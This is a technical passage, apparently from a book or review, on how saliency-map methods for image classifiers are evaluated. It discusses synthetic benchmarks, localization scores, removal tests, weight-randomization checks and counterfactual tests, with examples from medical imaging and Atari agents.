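Real models may use several features together, which a single watermark can't represent. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced a benchmark, SMERF, to test this. Its images are 64 × 64 pixels with a black background. Each may contain a letter (A or B), a large box (10 × 10) and a small box (4 × 4), all white and randomly placed, which makes 12 possible combinations.

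The researchers labeled the images by seven rules and trained networks on each. Under one of the two simple rules, the label is 1 if the large box is present. Under the other, it depends on the letter. The five complex rules involve several objects. One of them works like this:

- If the large box is present, the label is 1 with the small box and 0 without it.
- If the large box is absent, the label is 1 for a B and 0 for an A.

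They then checked that each network was almost perfectly accurate on new images of every combination. This is stronger evidence than high overall accuracy, because some combinations differ by only one object. If a network gives the right label both with and without the small box, they know when that box changes its answer, but not whether the network uses the whole box or just a corner.

Kim and colleagues measured the share of a map's saliency on the relevant objects (mass accuracy) and the share on the irrelevant objects. The rest is on the background. A map succeeds if more than half its saliency is on the relevant objects, and fails if more of its saliency is on the irrelevant objects than on the relevant ones.

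They tested ten methods by their count, some in several versions. Under the simple rules, all except gradients, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation had an average mass accuracy above 0.5. Scores fell as irrelevant objects appeared, although the rule stayed the same. Only one version of DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's value with its value for a reference image, succeeded on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects.

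Every method's average fell under the complex rules. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT averaged barely above 0.5, and Grad-CAM dropped further. Only one version of LRP succeeded on every combination under any complex rule, and it did so only under the rule that required both boxes. Maps from integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a viewer couldn't have used them to work out which rule the network followed.

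Part of the decline may come from smaller targets, since the small box is often relevant under the complex rules but never under the simple ones. The small box has 16 pixels and the large one has 100, so a map that spreads its saliency evenly over both scores 0.86 if only the large box is relevant and 0.14 if only the small one is. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because under the rule above, all the methods clearly failed on images that contained a letter and the large box but not the small one, where the mask marks the large box.

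The mask is debatable for these images, because the letter would matter if the large box were absent. Suppose that the letter is B and that the network outputs 0.5 for a blank image, 1 for the letter alone, and 0 for the large box with or without the letter. The Shapley value of the letter is ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (0 − 0)] = 0.25, and that of the box is ½ × [(0 − 0.5) + (0 − 1)] = −0.75. A map with exactly these values gives the letter some importance and still has a mass accuracy of 0.75. Disagreement over whether the letter counts as important is therefore too small to explain a score below 0.5.

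The black background helped Gradient×Input and integrated gradients with a black baseline, as a grey baseline helped integrated gradients in CLEVR-XAI. When Kim and colleagues replaced the background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result was far below 0.5, even under the simple rules.

### Images that can't affect the output

A network that follows the planted rule may still respond slightly to other parts of the image. Researchers can prevent this by disconnecting those parts from the output.

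The grid pointing game arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid. The evaluator makes a map for one class and divides the positive saliency in that class's cell by the positive saliency in the whole grid. This is mass accuracy with negative values set to zero, and a uniform map scores 0.25. The test assumes that the other cells contain no evidence for the class, but *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows that this can be wrong. In a grid with two breeds of dog, the model's score for one breed also depended on the other dog, so saliency on both may have been correct.

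Rao, Böhle and Schiele's DiFull test passes each of the four photographs in a grid through the convolutional layers separately and calculates its class scores without the other three, so nothing in the other cells can affect those scores. This is equivalent to setting the connections between cells to zero. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), they point out that blanking out pixels is a weaker intervention, because the shape and position of the blank patch can still affect the output.

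One test used inputs with two photographs of the same class, in the top left and bottom right corners, and explained the score for the top left one. The bottom right photograph looks relevant but has no influence on that score. The test used 2,000 maps from each method.

Gradient-based methods inevitably scored almost perfectly on DiFull, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. DiFull therefore can't be used to distinguish good gradient-based methods from bad ones. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time, also did well, because covering a disconnected patch changes nothing. RISE did poorly, because its random masks can give credit to irrelevant pixels that are visible together with relevant ones.

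Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class because it averages gradients, which also hurt its results in CLEVR-XAI. If it split its saliency evenly between the two corners, it would score 0.5. LayerCAM, a related method that doesn't average gradients, avoided this mistake.

LRP also scored almost perfectly, but the disconnection alone doesn't ensure this. LRP's result can depend on how the network is implemented, and Rao and colleagues note that someone could construct a network with the same outputs in which LRP assigns saliency to disconnected cells.

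In DiFull, only the unimportant regions are known for certain. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't judge the saliency within the correct cell, because they don't know which parts of the photograph the network uses. A map that spreads all its saliency evenly over the top left cell scores 1, even if it was made without using the network.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

The grid tests also showed that the usual comparison between Grad-CAM and gradient methods is unfair. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, starting from features that earlier layers have computed, while gradient methods usually go back to the pixels. In the ordinary grid test, Rao and colleagues found that integrated gradients and Gradient×Input did poorly at the pixels but about as well as Grad-CAM at the final convolutional layer. The later study found the same trend in seven networks.

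Blurring a map from integrated gradients also raised its score. On VGG11, a strongly blurred map computed at the input pixels scored higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer. Blurring hardly changes the mass accuracy of a map with no negative values, but these maps contain negative values, which cancel nearby positive ones when blurred. Suppose two pixels in the correct cell have saliency +3 and −2, and two pixels in another cell have +2 and −3. Keeping only the positive values gives a score of 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. If the evaluator averages each pair before removing the negative values, both pixels in the correct cell become +0.5 and both in the other cell become −0.5, so the score is 1.

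### Networks built by hand

Neither disconnecting cells nor training a network on planted features establishes which features matter within a cell. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both supposed to matter. A network trained on these images reached 100 per cent training accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. The researchers therefore set a network's weights by hand.

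Their main network finds which of several colours covers the most pixels. Red, green and blue values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the network first needs a way to recognize a particular number. It uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

step(*x*, *i*) = ReLU(ReLU(*x* − *i*) − ReLU(*x* − *i* − 1))

For whole numbers, step(*x*, *i*) is 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 otherwise. To recognize the number 5, the network calculates step(*x*, 4) − step(*x*, 5). The result is 1 − 0 = 1 if *x* is 5, and 1 − 1 = 0 if *x* is 7. Three such detectors check the red, green and blue values of a pixel. Adding their outputs, subtracting 2 and applying ReLU gives 1 only if all three match.

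The network then counts the pixels of each target colour. Each of these pixels adds the same amount to its colour's total, so they all matter equally. Pixels of the colour in question count for the answer, pixels of the other target colours count against it, and the background has no effect. The mask therefore marks every pixel that affects the answer and shows whether it counts for or against.

Zhang and colleagues score maps by precision and recall. Precision is mass accuracy computed with absolute values. For recall, they scale the map so that its values lie between −1 and 1, then average the absolute saliency of the important features. Recall penalizes a map for missing important features, which is reasonable here because the network uses every marked pixel. In the ten-feature example, dividing by the largest value, 0.9, gives a recall of 1.7/(0.9 × 3) = 0.63, which happens to equal the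 precision. Raising feature 1 from 0.9 to 10 increases precision to 0.915 but lowers recall to 0.36.

They combine precision and recall with a harmonic mean, called F1, and require at least 0.5 for a pass. The results depended heavily on the settings:

- Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background, a dark grey with the values (20, 20, 20). With a black baseline, both failed.
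- LIME treats groups of similar pixels as single features. It passed with two of three ways of forming the groups and failed with the third.
- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed when the researchers ignored signs and failed when they scored positive or negative saliency separately.
- Grad-CAM passed for pixels that counted in favour of the answer, after the researchers blurred the mask to allow for its coarse maps.

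### Deletion and insertion against a known mask

Researchers can also use a complete mask to check tests that don't need one. Zhang and colleagues ranked the saliency methods by F1 for positive features and compared this ranking with the rankings from insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of *N* features and checks whether the change in output matches their total saliency.

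They repeated the comparison with a second version of the network. In the first, unfamiliar colours have no effect. In the second, they disrupt the pixel counts in unpredictable ways, which imitates how a trained network may react to images unlike its training data. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and averages 0 if they are unrelated. All six correlations were positive:

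| Test | Unfamiliar colours have no effect | Unfamiliar colours disrupt the output |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The disruption lowered every correlation and left the insertion ranking almost unrelated to the ranking by mask. This supports the criticism that perturbation tests partly measure a network's reaction to strange images.

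Insertion reached only 0.42 without the disruption, which strange images don't explain. One likely reason is that insertion depends only on the order of the saliency values, while F1 depends on their size. The correlations are also imprecise. With ten methods in the ranking, for example, a correlation would have to be about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

### Whether the results carry over to ordinary models

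One objection to all these tests is that a network that counts coloured pixels can be understood without a saliency map. Zhang and colleagues accept that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. For instance, its colour detectors respond only within one brightness level of the target, so its gradients are zero for almost every other colour, which is rare in trained networks.

They reply that developers usually present saliency methods as suitable for a whole class of networks, and a single failure refutes such a claim. Yang and Kim add that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. Kim and colleagues regard their scores as a rough upper limit on performance in practice, and the lower scores with stadium backgrounds support this view.

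The reply is convincing about the burden of proof. Someone who wants to rely on a method after it has failed on a simple network should explain why it would work on a complicated one. Sometimes they can, because the complicated network may lack the cause of the failure. Grad-CAM failed in DiFull because it averages gradients that differ between the two corners. Many image classifiers average their final features over the whole image and then apply a single linear layer, which makes the gradient at the final convolutional layer the same at every position, so averaging it loses nothing. The failure does carry over to networks that treat positions differently, such as the Relation Network in CLEVR-XAI.

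Success carries over less well than failure, and even the order of the methods changes from one constructed test to another:

| Method | BAM | SMERF | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Low contrast, few false positives | Below 0.5 even under simple rules | Almost perfect |
| Guided Backpropagation | Maps hardly change between networks | Below 0.5 even under simple rules | Almost perfect |
| Integrated gradients | Often highlights a dog without effect | Above 0.5 under simple rules, barely under complex ones | Almost perfect |
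| Grad-CAM | Among the best on all three scores | Above 0.5 under simple rules, large drop under complex ones | Highlights a disconnected photograph |

Choosing a method by its rank on any one of these tests would therefore be a mistake. It is safer to use the tests to find a method's particular faults, then check whether the network being explained could trigger them.

To make the test more relevant, Zhou and colleagues recommend that before analysing the real model, developers train a similar one that has to use a known feature and check that their saliency method highlights it. A hospital worried about timestamps on X-rays could assign random labels to its own images, add timestamps to one class and train the same kind of network. If the method misses the timestamps there, its failure to highlight them in the real model is little evidence that the real model ignores them. But the hospital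 can run this check only for artefacts it has thought of, and a method that finds a timestamp may still miss a faint difference in contrast between two scanners.

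## Whether a higher score means a more faithful explanation

Outside constructed tests, evaluators rarely know which features a model relies on. They often treat a high localization score as evidence of a faithful map anyway, and the inference runs like this:

1. The map agrees with the mask.
2. The mask marks what the model uses.
3. Therefore, the map shows what the model uses.

Mass accuracy, ROC AUC and the other localization scores measure only the first premise. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion applies only to the tested inputs. People usually want to trust the saliency method on other inputs and models too, and for that, the agreement between the map and the mask has to result from what the model does.

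### A map that ignores the model

Suppose someone uses a segmentation program's output as a saliency map, giving each cow pixel in a photograph a saliency of 1 and every other pixel 0. Against a mask of the cow, the map's mass accuracy, rank accuracy and ROC AUC are all 1. But the program would produce the same map for a classifier that uses the cow, one that uses the grass and one with random weights. The map correctly explains only the first classifier, and only by luck.

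Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran a real version of this comparison. They trained classifiers to detect pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) and pneumonia on chest X-rays, and scored eight saliency methods against radiology annotations. They also scored networks trained to locate the disease directly, and a fixed map made by averaging the masks of other patients. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve:

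| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |

These scores do not measure faithfulness to the classifier, because a separate network with no connection to it would score best. Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend such networks for finding the abnormality, but the networks' outputs explain nothing about the classifier.

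### A faithful map that scores badly

Suppose that one hospital treats most of the patients with malignant tumours, and its scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image. A classifier learns to diagnose malignancy from the mark. An accurate map puts all its saliency on the mark, so its mass accuracy against an outline of the tumour is 0. If the mark covers 2 per cent of the unimportant pixels, the map's ROC AUC is 0.49, because every tumour pixel ranks below those pixels and ties with the other 98 per cent. A map that wrongly highlighted the tumour would get a perfect score and hide the classifier's reliance on the mark.

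Researchers call a feature like the mark a shortcut because it predicts the label in one dataset but has little to do with the disease. Real datasets contain shortcuts. In *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, Wallis and Buvat (2022) classified tumours with high accuracy without using any information about the tumour. They attribute this to the radiologists' choice of which slices of each scan to include. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* describes a shortcut that comes from preparing the images. Digitally removing the skull steered a network towards features such as brain volume.

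### One score for two unknowns

A localization score depends on both the map and the model:

| | Model relies on the tumour | Model relies on the scanner mark |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate map | High score | Low score |
| Inaccurate map | Low score | Low score, or high if the map highlights the tumour |

A low score alone therefore can't tell a bad map from a bad model.

A low score is stronger evidence of an inaccurate map when the evaluator already has reason to think the model relies on the tumour. Suppose half of all maps are accurate, inaccurate maps always miss the tumour, and 90 per cent of models rely on the tumour, whether or not their maps are accurate. Out of 100 cases, 50 have a low score because the map is inaccurate, and five because an accurate map shows a shortcut. A low score then means an inaccurate map 91 per cent of the time. If only half of the models rely on the tumour,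 25 cases have a low score because of a shortcut, and the figure falls to 67 per cent.

### Better localization in a brain-tumour classifier

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested whether training that improves localization also improves faithfulness. They used the dataset that Wallis and Buvat had criticized, which contains 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three types of brain tumour. Radiologists had outlined every tumour. They divided the patients into five groups, or folds, and tested on each fold in turn, so no patient appeared in both the training and test data.

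They trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, in two ways. One version learned only to classify. The other also learned to produce consistent Grad-CAM maps: if someone flips or crops the image, the map should change in the same way. For each image, the extra training penalty is:

penalty = −ln(exp(*c*/0.5) / Σ exp(*c*ⱼ/0.5))

Here *c* is the similarity between the original image's map, after flipping or cropping, and the map of the flipped or cropped image. The sum covers *c* and the similarities to the maps of the other images in the same training batch. With only one other image, the penalty is 0.37 if *c* is 0.9 and the similarity to the other map is 0.5. It rises to 0.69 if both similarities are 0.9. Training therefore rewards maps that differ from image to image, which may favour small spots over diffuse maps. The training doesn't use the tumour outlines.

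The averages over the five folds were:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion AUC (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

IROF, or iterative removal of features, is a removal test that divides the image into patches of similar pixels and removes the most salient patches first.

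Both localization scores improved for all three types of tumour. But in the removal tests, insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should report localization and faithfulness separately, and not treat a gain in one as a gain in the other.

The insertion and deletion AUCs both rose by 0.05, so the gap between them stayed at 0.37. This would happen if the second network kept a higher probability for the correct class on partly blanked images, even if its maps were no more faithful than the first network's. Any comparison of removal scores between two networks has this problem, because the networks may respond differently to damaged images.

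The results for individual tumour types support the same conclusion. With ordinary training, the insertion AUC was 0.96 for meningiomas and 0.43 for pituitary tumours, while the deletion AUC was 0.69 for meningiomas and 0.07 for pituitary tumours. The meningioma maps therefore score far better on insertion but far worse on deletion, probably because the network tends to label damaged images as meningioma, whatever the map highlights.

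The study used only one dataset, one network design, one saliency method and one random seed. The five folds show how much the results vary between groups of patients, but not between training runs. The standard deviations of the insertion and deletion AUCs were 0.06 to 0.07, so differences of 0.05 may be noise. The study therefore found no clear gain in faithfulness, but it didn't show that there was none. The researchers checked the consistency that the training was supposed to improve only by looking at examples.

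Even after consistency training, 82 per cent of the saliency fell outside the tumour. Some of that saliency may be correct, because a network can classify the images in this dataset even when the tumour is hidden. In most other datasets, the same percentage would suggest poor maps.

### Why removal tests can't settle the question

Removal tests measure what the model's output depends on, so they seem like a natural way to check whether a higher-scoring map is more faithful. But the network needs a value for every pixel, and the test result can depend more on what the evaluator puts in place of the removed pixels than on the map.

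Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tried four ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans. Their classifier, a transformer, had to choose between no lesion, a benign lesion and a malignant one. They replaced patches with black, white or the darkest value in the image, or blocked them inside the network so that no replacement was necessary. The table gives deletion AUCs for a random map and three of the saliency methods, with lower values better:

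| Map | Black | Darkest value | White | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average gradients, was no better than a random map with black patches but clearly better when the patches were blocked. Grad-CAM scored 0.008 above the random map with black patches and 0.176 above it with blocked ones.

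The black and white values were outside the range of any test image, and Poolpol and colleagues think the unfamiliar inputs made the methods look alike. The random map's average score of 0.355 with black patches supports this. It is close to the one-third probability of a three-way guess, so a few black patches anywhere may be enough to destroy the prediction. Blocking avoids the problem but works only in transformers. The classifier was right on just 57 per cent of 116 test scans, so the ranking of methods might differ with a more accurate classifier.

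No replacement value is neutral for every kind of image. Boggust and colleagues note that black pixels on an X-ray can indicate a fracture, so black is a misleading baseline for integrated gradients. Black would be a poor replacement value in a deletion test for the same reason. Kuturin and colleagues tested their region-based methods on an early version of their AI-image detector. With the same maps and detector, they found that replacing regions with an average colour instead of a blur reversed whether the methods scored better or worse than a random map.

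Evaluators can avoid unfamiliar inputs by retraining the network on images with the salient features removed. If the retrained network is still accurate, the removed features weren't necessary. But Schwenke and Atzmueller point out that the removal can reveal the label. If a map outlines a bird and the evaluator blanks out the outline, the hole is still shaped like a bird. The retrained network is also a different model from the one the map was supposed to explain.

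An accurate map can also fail a removal test when features are redundant, as with the cow's head and body. Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore prefer to remove the least salient features first and check how long the model stays accurate.

Removal tests are still useful despite these weaknesses. Kuturin and colleagues' edge detector and central blob did very well in the pointing game, but neither clearly beat a random map in the deletion test. On edited photographs, 12 of the 17 maps they compared with the random map did beat it. One of these 12 had a lower average precision against the edited region than random noise (0.138 compared with 0.170), so it would have looked worthless on localization alone. An earlier version of the edit detector called 96 of 100 edited photographs genuine. No map beat the random one on that version, probably because there was hardly any response to explain.

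Selvaraju and colleagues evaluated interpretability and faithfulness separately when they introduced Grad-CAM. They used localization and human studies to argue that the maps were easy to interpret, and tested faithfulness by comparing the maps with occlusion maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Both were higher than for earlier methods, but still weak for maps that are supposed to show the same thing.

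### Randomizing the weights or the labels

The weight-randomization test detects more directly whether a map ignores the model. The segmentation program fails this test because its output stays identical when the weights are random. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM both failed too, and their maps also barely changed when the researchers randomized one layer at a time.

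In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could learn only by memorizing individual images. It reached over 95 per cent accuracy on the training set. A map that explains how images relate to their labels should look very different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels. Gradient maps did change substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive saliency to most of a handwritten digit, which a viewer could easily take for a sensible explanation.

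"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" explains how a network with random weights can still produce a plausible map. Consider a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine results involving that pixel are positive. In an evenly coloured area, the results are all positive or all negative, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, the mix of positive and negative results changes, and so does the gradient. Even a random filter can therefore trace outlines, and if an annotator has marked the outlined object, the map gets some credit for it.

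Passing the randomization test is weak evidence by itself that a saliency map is faithful. A program that generated random noise, using the network's weights as the seed, would also pass, because randomizing the weights would completely change its map.

Arun and colleagues tested saliency methods on both localization and sensitivity to weight randomization. A method passed the randomization test if its maps from the trained and fully randomized networks were less similar than its maps of two different X-rays. XRAI, which scores whole segments of the image using integrated gradients, had the best localization on both datasets but failed the randomization test on both. Its maps keep the shapes of the image segments whatever the weights are, which may explain the failure. They still depended partly on the weights, since localization was significantly worse with random ones.

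Guided Backpropagation, by contrast, passed the test on both datasets, unlike in Adebayo and colleagues' study, perhaps because chest X-rays look so alike that the threshold was easy to meet. But on pneumonia, its maps from a randomized network located the disease about as well as those from the trained one. The same was true of integrated gradients, and two smoothed methods did better with random weights. For these four methods, the localization score on pneumonia is no evidence that the maps reflect anything the classifier learned.

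### Counterfactual tests of Atari agents

Even when a map responds to the model and highlights the right region, people may misinterpret how the model uses that region. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 11 papers on game-playing networks and found 46 claims based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the network's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

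Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this kind by changing the state of the game and recalculating the maps. A counterfactual test like this produces a scene that the game could have drawn, or nearly could, so it avoids the grey squares and blurred patches of removal tests.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and opening a tunnel through the wall is a good strategy. The saliency maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the network had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should move the saliency with it. But the saliency grew weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Mirroring the whole scene didn't preserve the saliency either. The network may have responded to something at that place on the screen without recognizing tunnels in general.

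In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers fixed the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how well the network played, usually because it died earlier, but the saliency on the score stayed much the same. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in performance (coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27). The maps correctly identified the score as important but didn't show how it affected the network's play.

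The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Distance and saliency had no consistent relationship over 1,000 frames, although the claim looked true to someone watching the game. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their results are mainly evidence against the way people interpret the maps. In Breakout, for example, the original map may have accurately shown which pixels affected the network in that frame. A high score against a mask of the tunnel would then have been correct, but it would have been poor evidence that the network aims at tunnels.

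### When localization scores measure the right thing

The best defence of localization scores is that researchers can test the second premise. If they have independent evidence that a model relies on the marked region, a map that puts its saliency elsewhere is wrong, and the score measures the error. Constructed benchmarks provide such evidence by design. In the earlier calculation, if every model relied on the tumour, every low score would come from an inaccurate map.

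For an ordinary model, researchers can alter the marked region and see whether the answers change, without using a saliency map. *Saliency-R1* (2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images and was trained to put its saliency on marked regions. Compared with the original model, the trained model lost more accuracy when noise was added to the foreground and less when it was added to the background. This suggests that the training changed both the model's maps and what it relies on. However, the noisy images are unfamiliar inputs, and because the result is an average, the model may still use the background for some questions.

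Localization scores can also test the model instead of the map, if the map is known to be faithful. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) asked ten people per image or text to select the parts most representative of its subject, and combined their choices into a graded mask. They assume the maps are faithful, and state that the benchmark isn't meant to measure how well a map reflects the model. Under that assumption, a low score means the model uses features people wouldn't expect, which is how someone would discover the scanner mark.

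Even with evidence that the model relies on the marked region, a map that ignores the model, such as the segmentation program's, can still score well. Evaluators can check for this by also scoring maps from a network with random weights, as Arun and colleagues did. If the score hardly falls, the agreement with the mask comes from the image or the saliency method rather than from what the network learned.
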